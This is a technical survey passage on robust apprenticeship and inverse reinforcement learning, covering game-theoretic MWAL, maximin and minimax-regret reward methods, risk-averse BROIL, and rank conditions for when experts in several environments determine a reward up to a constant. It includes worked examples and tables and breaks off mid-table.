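Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method for apprenticeship learning assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as a car's speed. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals, which form the vector $\mu(\pi)$. If the agent matches the expert's totals $\mu_E$, it matches the expert's value whatever the weights are. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire pointed out a drawback of this method, which is that the agent's performance stays close to the expert's even when the expert performs badly.

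Their alternative is to maximise the agent's advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights:

$$v^{*}=\max_{\psi}\;\min_{w}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

Here $\psi$ is a random mixture of policies. The agent draws one policy at the start and keeps to it. The weights $w$ are nonnegative and sum to one, so the designer must already know that more of each feature is better. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the opponent chooses first. The agent would then know the reward and could plan for it, doing at least as well as the expert. So $v^{*}$ can't be negative, and it is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature.

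Syed and Schapire solve the game with an algorithm called MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning). It starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current weights.
2. Estimate that policy's feature totals.
3. Shrink every weight, and shrink it most where the policy did best relative to the expert.

The opponent's weight therefore moves towards the features on which the agent does worst. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns an even mixture of the $T$ policies. The required number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the number of rounds. The corresponding bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm grows more than a hundredfold.

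Syed and Schapire tested MWAL in a driving simulator, using features that favoured speed and penalised collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and kept leaving the road. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced all of this, while MWAL drove at medium speed, hit no cars and stayed on the road. When the expert was fast but careless, MWAL matched the expert's speed and cut collisions from 1.1 a second to 0.5.

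These improvements come from the designer's knowledge of which features are good. A designer who isn't sure can include both a feature and its negative, but if every feature has its negative, $v^{*}$ is zero and the agent can only imitate the expert. MWAL can also run without an expert if $\mu_E$ is set to zero. It then maximises the lowest value, and in the simulator the agent again drove at medium speed without accidents.

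### Experts who worked elsewhere

Syed and Schapire compare the agent with an expert in the same environment. Huang and colleagues drop this comparison and use the demonstrations only to restrict the opponent. The opponent may choose weights $w$ only if, in every demonstration environment $k$, the expert comes within $\varepsilon_k$ of the best possible value:

$$w\cdot\mu_{E,k}\;\ge\;w\cdot\mu_k(\pi)-\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

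The agent then chooses the policy whose lowest value over these weights is highest in its own environment. That environment can have a different layout and different dynamics as long as the features are the same. Under this rule, the agent takes the bottom route, which is certain to be worth 90, over the expert's top route, which might be worth only 70.

Each policy gives one inequality, so there are too many to list, but testing a particular $w$ is easy. The learner plans for $w$ in each demonstration environment. If the resulting policy beats the expert by more than $\varepsilon_k$, the inequality for that policy fails, so $w$ is not allowed. The failed inequality also rules out every other $w$ on the same side of a plane. A procedure that either accepts $w$ or returns a failed inequality is called a separation oracle.

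The ellipsoid method uses such answers to find a solution. It begins with an ellipsoid that contains all the points still in question and tests the centre. If the centre fails, the method discards everything on the wrong side of the plane, draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest, and repeats. The agent's possible feature totals also form a convex set, and a planner can provide its separation oracle. Huang and colleagues prove that combining the two oracles gives the exact maximin policy in polynomial time if the planner is exact. The combined algorithm is slow in practice because each query about the agent's totals takes a full run of the ellipsoid method.

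They therefore also give a faster approximate algorithm. In each round, each player makes the best reply to the sum of the other's past choices plus some random noise, and the agent ends up with an even mixture of its policies. With $k$ features and $T$ rounds, the mixture's guaranteed value falls short of the maximin value by at most

$$\frac{k^{2}\big(6+4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\xi$. For five features, 5,000 rounds and 95% confidence, this is about 4.8. That is a loose bound when no weight can exceed 1, so the case for the fast algorithm depends mostly on its experiments.

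In one experiment, the expert crossed a ten-by-ten grid with four kinds of terrain, and the maximin agent had to cross a fifty-by-fifty grid that also contained a fifth kind. Over 100 runs, the agent never entered the fifth terrain, and it used the other four in about the same proportions as the expert. A baseline agent that gave the fifth terrain a random penalty sometimes crossed it. When one move in ten went in a random direction, the maximin agent kept further away from the fifth terrain but occasionally landed on it.

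Another experiment shows the effect of adding a second environment. A cart has to balance a pole on a track with a blue zone on the left and a yellow zone on the right. One expert's environment had only the blue zone, which gave a reward of −2 per step, and the expert stayed to the right of it. An agent that learned from this expert alone avoided both zones. A second expert's environment had only the yellow zone, which gave a reward of +2 per step. An agent that learned from both experts moved over a wider range, which extended further to the right.

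### Why regret is harder to compute

For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so the opponent in a maximin problem minimises a linear function over a convex set, which is easy. Regret also includes the value of the best policy for each reward, which is a maximum of linear functions. Regret is therefore convex in the reward, and the opponent has to maximise it. The maximum lies at a corner of the set, but there can be exponentially many corners, and a search that moves from corner to corner can get stuck at one that is not the maximum. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, according to *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010).

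*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) had already given an exact method that works for small problems. It was designed for a user who can't put exact numbers on a reward, but it also accepts limits inferred from an expert's behaviour. The method keeps a short list of the opponent's possible replies, each consisting of a reward and the best policy for it, and alternates between two problems. First it finds the policy that minimises the largest regret against the replies on the list. Then it finds which of all possible replies gives that policy the most regret, and adds it to the list. It stops when the new reply gives the policy no more regret than the replies already on the list.

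For the menu $\{u,v\}$, the method might start with $u$. The opponent's worst reply is $R_2$, which gives a regret of 3. With only $R_2$ on the list, the agent switches to $v$, and the worst reply becomes $R_1$, which gives a regret of 4. With both on the list, the agent plays $u$ with probability $4/7$. The method then stops because no reply causes expected regret above $12/7$.

Finding the worst reply takes nearly all the computing time, because it requires a program with a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. Planning backwards one step at a time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, would not work, because it would let the opponent change the reward at every step. Regan and Boutilier found that letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values was much faster and changed the minimax regret by well under 10% on average in small random problems. But this gives a lower bound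 on the minimax regret, so it can't be used to guarantee that a policy is safe.

Regan and Boutilier's 2010 method relies on the opponent's reply always including a policy that is optimal for some allowed reward. If the learner can list all such policies, called nondominated, it can find the worst reply by solving one small linear program for each. The length of the list depends mainly on how many numbers define the reward. In random problems with 64 states, the list averaged 2 policies for two reward parameters, 10 for four, 760 for six and about 6,100 for eight. Building it took about a second for two parameters and 22 hours for eight. With a reward that depended on two attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 only lengthened the list from about 3 policies to 11. Describing the reward with a few features therefore helps far more than simplifying the environment. Their later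 paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, acknowledges that the full list is usually too long to be useful, and instead adjusts an approximate list as the learner finds out more about the reward.

The shape of the set of allowed rewards also affects how hard it is to find the worst case. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) allows any feature weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. This set has only two corners per feature, so a single linear program can check them all. The opponent also chooses what the expert would have done in states outside the data. *ROIL* measures regret against the resulting expert policy, so the expert need not be optimal. But excluding weights under which the expert does badly gives the set more corners. *ROIL* then draws weights at random and keeps the tenth that fit the expert best, which may miss the worst case.

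### Which missing information matters

The same calculation can help the learner decide what to ask. Regan and Boutilier's program asks the user whether the reward for a particular state and action exceeds some number. To pick the state and action, it multiplies the remaining uncertainty about each pair's reward by how often the agent's policy, or the opponent's, visits that pair. In problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the program needed fewer than 100 questions on average to reduce the largest possible regret to zero. About two thirds of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remained, but none of it affected which policy was best.

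Choosing policies and questions by maximin value worked less well than choosing them by minimax regret. After the first few questions, the regret-based program even had the higher guaranteed value, because its questions were more informative. In a task that divided computing resources between servers, the regret-based program asked about 12% of the rewards, while the maximin version asked about 68%.

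### Comparing two policies

Lazzati and Metelli also consider the worst case, but they include the task in the problem definition. Each item of feedback removes some rewards from the feasible set, and the task determines what the learner must output and how to measure the loss. In planning for new dynamics, for example, the learner outputs a policy, and the loss is that policy's regret. They offer no efficient algorithm for this task. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, instead estimates how much the expert would prefer one given policy to another in a target environment.

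If the difference in value ranges from $m$ to $M$ over the feasible set, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint $(M+m)/2$. Its largest possible error is $(M-m)/2$, which is the uninformativeness of the feedback for this task. Both $m$ and $M$ are easy to compute because they are the minimum and maximum of a linear function over a convex set.

Rob-ReL accepts demonstrations from several environments, each from an expert whose regret is at most some known tolerance, together with comparisons between trajectories or between policies. It estimates the experts' occupancy measures and the dynamics of the demonstration environments from samples, then searches for $m$ and $M$. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, its error is at most the uninformativeness plus $\epsilon$. The numbers of samples and iterations grow polynomially with the size of the problem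 and $1/\epsilon$. The theorem requires some reward to satisfy every constraint with strict inequality. No reward can do this when an expert's tolerance is zero, because regret can't be negative, so the theorem doesn't cover experts assumed to be exactly optimal.

In an illustration of Rob-ReL, Alice values a ball at 0.7, a triangle at 0.2 and a square at 0.1. The learner has six items of feedback and must estimate how much she prefers one way of driving past these objects to another. The true answer is 0.39. The feasible rewards allow any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL's estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Since the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers, so the estimate of 0.2 would be misleading without the error bound. The simulation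 used exact policies and dynamics, so it didn't test the guarantee for finite samples.

The upper limit $M$ is also the most that the second policy could lose to the first. To find a policy's largest regret, we would have to compute $M$ against every nondominated alternative. Each comparison is easy, but there may be thousands of them.

### What a limit on rewards decides

In their work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli point out that worst-case regret can be infinite for every policy unless we limit the rewards. The junction example shows that knowing the scale of the expert's reward doesn't solve this. Suppose we shape the true reward with a potential of $z$ in the east room and 0 elsewhere. In the original layout, turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0 for every $z$, so no expert there, noisy or optimal, can reveal $z$. With the corridors swapped, turning right is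 worth $0.9z$ and turning left is worth $1-0.9z$. If $z$ is large and positive, turning left loses $1.8z-1$. If it is large and negative, turning right loses $1-1.8z$. Without a limit on $z$, both losses are unbounded, and randomising between the turns doesn't help.

Suppose these are the only candidates and every reward lies between −1 and 1. Turning left can then lose at most 1 and turning right at most 3. Under minimax regret, the agent turns left 75% of the time, with an expected regret of at most 0.75. If we widen the range to between −10 and 10, it turns left 52.5% of the time, with an expected regret of up to about 10. The agent's behaviour changes only because the range does, since the demonstration is the same in both cases.

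The limit also explains why Huang and colleagues' agent avoided the fifth terrain. No demonstration said anything about that terrain, so the opponent could give it the lowest weight allowed. For example, suppose an agent can cross one square of unknown terrain or take a detour that costs 0.2:

| Allowed reward for the unknown square | Maximin value | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | detour | cross with probability 0.6 |
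| −1 to 0 | detour | cross with probability 0.2 |
| −0.1 to 0 | cross | cross |

With the widest range, minimax regret favours crossing, because the square might be worth 1 and the detour would miss it. A worst-case rule therefore does not always make an agent cautious about the unknown. The agent is cautious only if it uses maximin value with a low enough limit, or if there are grounds to believe that unknown terrain is rarely good.

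Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias comes from limiting each reward to between −1 and 1 rather than to some other bounded set. Doko and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute weights largely because this makes the calculation tractable, which is no reason to think that the expert's reward satisfies that limit. A limit on rewards needs as much justification as a prior, because it determines which rewards the agent considers.

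A demonstration in the swapped layout would remove the need for a limit on $z$. If an optimal expert turns left there too, $z$ can be at most about 0.56, and turning left is best for every remaining $z$.

### The prior behind a worst-case policy

The minimax theorem also connects worst-case regret to Bayesian regret. If there are finitely many candidates and the agent may randomise, then

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;\ell_R(T,\pi)\;=\;\max_{P}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\big[\ell_R(T,\pi)\big].$$

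The distribution that solves the right-hand side is Wald's least favourable prior, so a learner with no stated prior still acts as though it had one.

This prior may be hard to defend. At the junction with a limit of 1, it gives the largest allowed $z$ a probability of $3/4$, the smallest $1/4$, and the values in between zero. These probabilities come from the possible losses of 1 and 3, not from what experts tend to want. With a limit of 10, they are about 0.53 and 0.47.

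The mean reward under the least favourable prior also doesn't fully determine the solution. In $\{u,v\}$, for example, both $u$ and $v$ have a mean reward of 3 under this prior. Every mixture of them does too, so an agent that plans with the mean can't work out which mixture to choose.

Reusing this mean in other environments can increase worst-case regret. Of the menus $\{u,v\}$, $\{v,w\}$ and $\{u,w\}$, the last has the highest minimax regret, about 2.9. Under its least favourable prior, the mean reward is 3 for $v$ and about 2.9 for both $u$ and $w$. An agent that uses this mean in $\{u,v\}$ picks $v$ and can have a regret of 4, although it could have limited its expected regret there to $12/7$. The posterior mean reward works in every environment only because the prior stays the same.

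### When the output has to be one reward

If the learner must return a single reward, it can minimise the worst-case loss by choosing what Lazzati and Metelli call a Chebyshev centre of the feasible set. In ordinary geometry, a Chebyshev centre is the centre of the smallest ball that contains a set. Here, the distance from a reward estimate to a candidate reward is the regret of the policy that the estimate produces, measured under the candidate.

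One of the paper's examples shows how the centre can lie outside the feasible set. There are two candidate rewards and three actions. The first candidate gives the actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Planning with either candidate risks a regret of 1, while an estimate that ranks the third action first has a regret of 0.5 under both. Neither candidate ranks that action first, and a weighted average of them can at most tie it with the other two, so a Bayesian who considers only these candidates would never strictly prefer it. An agent that could toss a coin between the first two actions would also have an expected regret of 0.5. Although the estimate outside the feasible set does not explain what the expert did, it makes up for the agent's inability to randomise.

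To see what handing over a single reward can cost, consider three new outcomes and three new candidates:

| | $l$ | $m$ | $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under $R_3$ | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward under $R_4$ | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward under $R_5$ | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the agent can't randomise, minimax regret picks $l$ from $\{l,m\}$, with a largest regret of 2, $m$ from $\{m,n\}$, also with a largest regret of 2, and $n$ from $\{l,n\}$, with a largest regret of 1. No single reward can reproduce all three choices, because it would have to rank $l$ above $m$, $m$ above $n$ and $n$ above $l$. The lowest regret that an agent using a single reward can guarantee across the three menus is 3, while an agent that repeats the worst-case calculation in each environment can guarantee 2. This favours giving the agent the whole set of candidate rewards when its designers want a worst-case guarantee and have enough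 compute.

### Between the average and the worst case

A learner may have a posterior that is informative but not reliable enough to justify planning with its mean. For this situation, Brown, Niekum and Petrik proposed Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL) in 2020, which Lazzati and Metelli describe as extending the Bayesian approach to measures of risk. BROIL maximises a weighted sum of average and bad-case performance:

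$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big].$$

The performance $\psi$ is either the policy's value or its value minus the expert's. $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, the conditional value at risk, is the average performance over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the posterior probability. The agent plans with the posterior mean when $\lambda=1$, and for the worst candidates in the posterior's support when $\lambda=0$ and $\alpha$ is close to 1.

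The robot in the earlier example crossed unfamiliar terrain because crossing was better than going around by 0.1 on average. With $\alpha=0.8$, the worst fifth of the probability consists of the 0.1 where crossing loses 8 and another 0.1 where it gains 1, which averages −3.5. Crossing is then better than going around only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.97, so even a small weight on the bad cases reverses the decision.

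Conditional value at risk is also a worst case over priors. Averaging over the worst fifth gives the same result as letting an opponent change the posterior by multiplying each candidate's probability by at most five. In the example, the opponent raises the probability that crossing is a mistake from 0.1 to 0.5, and the expected advantage is again −3.5. This suggests choosing $\alpha$ according to how wrong the posterior could be. A team that thinks its posterior is off by at most a factor of two can average over the worst half.

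Some of the worst case's problems come back in a milder form. If $\psi$ is the policy's value, the choice again depends on constants that no demonstration can reveal. Subtracting the expert's value removes them, but requires an expert in the same environment. We could apply the same measure of risk to regret, but then no single mean reward would work everywhere. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equally likely, averaging regret over the worst 85% lets the opponent set the probability of $R_1$ between about 0.41 and 0.59. That range includes the least favourable priors for both $\{u,v\}$ and $\{u,w\}$, so the agent behaves exactly as it would under minimax regret, with a different prior in each menu.

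## When can one reward be optimal under a whole family of transition functions?

Optimising the posterior mean reward minimises expected regret in every environment. An agent that minimises its largest regret uses a different prior in each menu, so there may be no single reward that makes all its choices optimal. We can check by searching for one. The same method works for choices made by experts, but then we also want to know which other rewards fit those choices, because any of them could fail in a new environment.

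### One reward for several given policies

Suppose we know which action $\pi_k(s)$ we want in every state $s$ of every environment $k$. A reward $R$ makes all of these policies optimal exactly when there are values $V_1,\dots,V_K$ such that, for every $k$, $s$ and $a$,

$$V_k(s)\;\ge\;R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_k(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s'),\qquad\text{with equality if }a=\pi_k(s).$$

The equalities make $V_k$ the value of the wanted policy. The inequalities ensure that no single change of action improves on it, which is enough to make the policy optimal. All the conditions are linear in the unknowns $R$ and $V_k$. The rewards that make the wanted policy optimal in one environment form a cone, as in Ng and Russell, and a reward that does so in every environment must lie in all the cones. Finding one is a linear program. With 100 states, 4 actions and 2 environments, it has 600 unknowns (400 rewards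 and 200 values) and 800 conditions, which an ordinary solver can handle easily.

As written, the program always has a solution, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. To exclude constant rewards, we require the value of each unwanted action to be at least $\delta$ below that of the wanted action, limit rewards to between −1 and 1, and maximise $\delta$. If the largest possible $\delta$ is positive, the solution is a reward that makes every wanted action strictly best. If it is zero, no such reward exists.

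Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use programs of this kind to help a designer turn a task into a reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For a set of acceptable policies, their program compares each one with the policies outside the set that differ from it by a single action, and maximises the margin between them. To cover several environments, they pool the constraints from all of them. The computing time remains polynomial if the reward can take any real value, but if it can take only a few fixed values, the problem is NP-hard even in one environment.

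A task can have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them. In Abel and colleagues' example, an agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. The desired actions take the agent to state 1 and keep it there, so the designer can reward state 1 and penalise state 2. In the other environment, the two actions have the opposite effects, so the same choices lead to state 2 and only a reward that favours state 2 makes them optimal.

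This example assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on state-action pairs. But if the task calls for the same action in a given state in every environment, the reward can simply be 0 for that action and −1 for every other action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses this construction to show which sets of policies can be the optimal ones for some reward. The formula doesn't contain the transition function, so it works in every environment. But an agent with this reward only replays fixed actions, as the agent did with the centroid for an optimal expert who visits every state.

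The problem is harder when the wanted action changes with the environment. In the earlier example with outcomes $l$, $m$ and $n$, the minimax-regret choices from the three menus formed a cycle, so the program would find no positive margin for a reward on outcomes. Any two of these choices fit a single reward, so checking the environments in pairs would not reveal the conflict.

Rewards for particular actions don't solve this problem in general. Suppose the agent chooses by pressing a left or right button, and each menu appears twice, with the buttons swapped the second time. A bonus for pressing left then helps the wanted outcome in one version and hurts it equally in the other. Adding the conditions for the two versions cancels the bonus and leaves the same contradiction.

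### What a set of experts leaves undetermined

When the policies come from experts who share a true reward, the cones all contain that reward, and we want to know how much else they share. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes the rewards that fit one expert under many kinds of noise. As we saw, an entropy-regularised expert's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping.

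With other kinds of noise, more rewards can be consistent with the expert's behaviour. One of their examples has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. An entropy-regularised expert with $\lambda=1$ takes the better action 88% of the time, from which we can infer the gap of 2. If the expert's preference for variety is instead a penalty on the squares of its action probabilities, it may take the better action every time. We could then lower the reward of the other action without changing the expert's behaviour.

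Safety limits have a similar effect. Suppose a rule prevents the entropy-regularised expert from taking the better action more than 75% of the time. The expert will take it 75% of the time for any gap of at least 1.1, so its behaviour no longer shows how large the gap is. A learner that ignores the limit would infer a gap of 1.1. For the rest of this comparison, we assume that experts are entropy-regularised and have no such limits, that $\lambda$ is known, and that policies are visible in every state.

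To compare the ambiguity in different environments, it helps to write shaping in matrix form. Let $E$ be the matrix that copies a function $v$ of the state to every action, so that $(Ev)(s,a)=v(s)$, and let $P_T$ be the one that averages it over next states, so that $(P_Tv)(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$. The changes to the reward that an expert in $T$ can't reveal are then

$$\mathcal{U}_T=\operatorname{im}(E-\gamma P_T)=\{(E-\gamma P_T)v:\;v\in\mathbb{R}^{|S|}\}.$$

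$\mathcal{U}_T$ is a linear subspace of dimension $|S|$, because $(E-\gamma P_T)v$ is zero only when $v$ is zero. If $(E-\gamma P_T)v=0$, then every $v(s)$ equals $\gamma$ times an average of the values of $v$, so the largest $|v(s)|$ is at most $\gamma$ times itself and must be zero. Constant rewards belong to $\mathcal{U}_T$ in every environment, since a constant $v=c$ changes every reward by $(1-\gamma)c$.

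An expert in $T_1$ narrows the reward down to $R^*+\mathcal{U}_{T_1}$ and an expert in $T_2$ to $R^*+\mathcal{U}_{T_2}$. The rewards that fit both are $R^*+(\mathcal{U}_{T_1}\cap\mathcal{U}_{T_2})$. The dimension of the intersection is the sum of the two dimensions minus the dimension of the space that the subspaces span together:

$$\dim(\mathcal{U}_{T_1}\cap\mathcal{U}_{T_2})=2|S|-\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma P_{T_1}\;\;\;E-\gamma P_{T_2}\,\big].$$

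Constants are always in the intersection, so its dimension is at least 1. The two experts therefore determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2|S|-1$. Rolland and colleagues derived this condition, which a computer can check. It is equivalent to an earlier condition by Cao and colleagues, who require that whenever two functions $v$ and $w$ satisfy $(E-\gamma P_{T_1})v=(E-\gamma P_{T_2})w$, at least one is constant. With more experts, we intersect more subspaces.

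### A pair that passes and a pair that fails

A small example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper shows what the rank measures. There are two states, 0 and 1, and two buttons, 0 and 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whichever button the agent presses. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that pressing button 0 in state 0 raises it by $\beta$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the matrix is

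$$\begin{bmatrix}0.325&-0.225&0.685&-0.585\\0.325&-0.225&0.775&-0.675\\-0.675&0.775&-0.225&0.325\\-0.675&0.775&-0.225&0.325\end{bmatrix}$$

The first two rows are for the two buttons in state 0, and the last two are for those in state 1. The last two rows are identical and the first three are independent, so the rank is 3. This equals $2\times2-1$, so the pair passes.

If $\beta=0$, the first two rows are also identical, so the rank falls to 2 and the pair fails. The buttons then don't affect where the agent goes in either environment. The experts' choices show which button they prefer in each state but not which state they would rather be in, so any bonus for being in state 1 fits their choices. With $\beta=0.1$, button 0 changes the agent's chance of being in state 0, so comparing how often the two experts press it in state 0 reveals how much they care about the state.

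The junction with its two layouts also fails. It has three states, so the rank would have to be 5. The rank is at most 4, because the agent has no choices once it is in a room, so each room contributes only one distinct row and the junction contributes two. This agrees with the earlier finding that a constant and the bonus for being at the junction are undetermined. Choosing a different second layout would not help unless the rooms offered a choice. Adding a third layout in which turning right leaves the agent at the junction would help, because the expert's willingness to stay would reveal the bonus, leaving only a constant undetermined.

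The test gives only a yes or no, and a pair passes even when $\beta$ is tiny. If the learner has to estimate the transition functions, random errors can make two identical rows look different, so a failing pair may appear to pass. The matrix's second smallest singular value is zero when the pair fails, so Rolland and colleagues guard against this by requiring the estimated value to exceed $\varepsilon\gamma\sqrt{2|A|}$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in each action's estimated transition matrix. With four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the threshold is about $2.5\varepsilon$. Handling errors in the experts' estimated policies requires a finer measure of how much the two subspaces differ, based on the principal angles between them.

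### Transfer to particular environments and to all nearby ones

A learner may not need to determine the reward up to a constant if it knows where the agent will work. An entropy-regularised agent in a target environment $T_3$ behaves correctly under every reward that fits the first two experts exactly when

$$\mathcal{U}_{T_1}\cap\mathcal{U}_{T_2}\subseteq\mathcal{U}_{T_3}.$$

In other words, any part of the reward that the two experts leave undetermined must make no difference in $T_3$. Rolland and colleagues state this as another rank condition, which is that adding the third environment to the matrix must raise its rank by $|S|$.

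In a layout where both rooms lead straight back to the junction, the undetermined bonus does not affect which way the agent should turn there, because the agent returns equally soon either way. The bonus does matter in the layout where turning right leaves the agent at the junction.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many experts we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state. For example, if a delivery robot's state includes the weather, adding a bonus for rain changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so no expert's behaviour can reveal the bonus. For the same reason, the bonus is harmless in any target environment where the robot still can't control the weather, but it would matter if the robot could choose between a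 rainy town and a dry one.

The requirement is much stricter if the target could be any environment in some neighbourhood. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward transfers exactly to every transition function near a given one only if the learner has determined the reward up to a constant. Their theorem also covers safety limits, and their later paper states the result for any full-dimensional set, meaning one that contains some transition function and all those close to it.

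Without safety limits, if the difference $\Delta$ between the learned and true rewards is harmless in every environment in the set, it must be constant. Let $T$ be an environment in the interior of the set. Since $\Delta$ is harmless in $T$, $\Delta=(E-\gamma P_T)v$ for some $v$. If $v$ isn't constant, we can pick one action in one state and shift a little of its probability from a next state where $v$ is low to one where $v$ is high, leaving all other transitions unchanged. If the shift is small enough, the new environment $T'$ is still in the set, so $\Delta=(E-\gamma P_{T'})w$ for some $w$. Every state has at least one action we didn't change, and the equations for those actions imply $w=v$. But then the equation for the changed action fails, because the average of $v$ over its next states has gone up while $\Delta$ has stayed the same. So $v$ must be constant, and so must $\Delta$.

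This result applies to agents that plan with an entropy bonus or something similar, whose behaviour responds to every small change in the reward. An agent that just takes the best action can tolerate a small error wherever that action is better by a clear margin, but this doesn't restore the guarantee, because the undetermined changes form a subspace. If the subspace contains $\Delta$, it also contains $1000\Delta$, which may be large enough to outweigh the true reward.

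### When the reward depends only on the state

Knowing that the reward depends only on the state removes most of the ambiguity, sometimes with just one environment. As we saw, the only shaping that remains uses functions $v$ whose average over next states doesn't depend on the action. Writing $T_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $a_0$ for any fixed action, this condition is

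$$(T_a-T_{a_0})\,v=0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Cao and colleagues show that one entropy-regularised expert determines the state reward up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only solutions. Rolland and colleagues show that two experts with different discount factors in a single environment determine a reward on state-action pairs under exactly the same condition. Demonstrations from a different environment or with a different discount factor can therefore supply the missing information.

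With deterministic transitions, we can check the condition by tracing which states the agent chooses between. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. One expert determines the reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The two rooms are linked because the agent chooses between them at the junction, but the junction isn't linked to any other state, so its bonus remains undetermined.

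Connected environments can fail too. On a chessboard where the agent must move to an adjacent square at every step, squares of the same colour are linked, but black squares are never linked to white ones because the agent never chooses between colours. With $\gamma=0.9$, we can add 0.9 to the reward on every black square and subtract 1 on every white square without changing any behaviour, since each gain on black cancels against the discounted loss on the next white square. If the agent can stay put on even one square, it can choose between colours there, and all the squares become linked.

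Fu, Luo and Levine's 2018 paper on AIRL gave a condition of this kind, called decomposability. Cao and colleagues point out that the original statement doesn't make the role of the actions precise and, on some readings, isn't sufficient. For example, if an environment has only one action, random transitions could link all its states, yet watching an expert would reveal nothing about the reward. When transitions are random, Cao and colleagues' version therefore also requires every state to have as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

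An optimal expert's choices don't show how much better one action is than another, so observing the expert in one environment is generally not enough to determine the reward. Amin and Singh determine a state reward up to shift and scale, but only by observing the expert in several suitably chosen environments.

The assumption that the reward depends only on the state is partly testable. A state reward can explain an entropy-regularised expert only if some $v$ satisfies

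$$\lambda\big(\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\log\pi_E(a_0\mid s)\big)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(T(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,a_0)\big)v(s')$$

for every state and action. With 100 states and 4 actions, this is 300 equations in 100 unknowns, so an expert who cares about its actions will usually violate some of them. At the junction there is only one such equation, and it always has a solution, which is why a single layout couldn't reveal the mistake there.

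### How often do environments differ enough?

Rolland and colleagues' experiments suggest that environments without special structure usually pass the test. In all 100 trials with randomly generated transition functions, 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35, as the test requires. A ten-by-ten grid also passed when the two environments differed only in how often a move went in a random direction (40% in one and 20% in the other). Two environments that differed only in their discount factor passed too. In each case, the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

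Rolland and colleagues then tried two environments with exogenous variables. In a grid where the state included the wind direction, each added expert reduced the ambiguity up to the fourth, and more experts didn't reduce it further. The four experts didn't determine the reward, but the reward recovered from them led to the right policy under wind patterns that none of the experts had faced. The researchers conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many values the wind can take.

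The other environment was a model of a firm choosing how much to invest as its productivity fluctuates. It had 400 states, so determining the reward up to a constant would have required a rank of 799. Observing two firms that faced different levels of volatility gave a rank of only 552, which leaves 248 dimensions of ambiguity instead of 1. The condition for transfer to a third, more volatile environment still held. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, observing the two firms was enough to determine it completely, including the constant, because no combination of these features is constant.

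The firm and the windy grid seem more typical of real applications than the random transition functions, since prices, weather and other people's behaviour are often at least roughly exogenous. Testing transfer to the intended targets is then more useful than asking whether the experts determine the reward. But that test doesn't protect an agent in environments left out of it, such as one where the agent can influence a variable that was exogenous for the experts.

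### Worst-case choices that fit no single reward

If some ambiguity does affect the target environments, the agent needs a criterion for choosing among the remaining rewards. We can now check whether a single reward could carry out a worst-case criterion everywhere, by treating the choices it makes in each environment as the given policies. In the four-outcome example, $u$, $v$, $w$ and $x$ are worth 7, 3, 0 and 2 under $R_1$, and 0, 3, 5 and 2 under $R_2$. Without randomising, these are the largest regrets in two menus:

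| Menu | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{u,v\}$ | 3 | 4 | not available |
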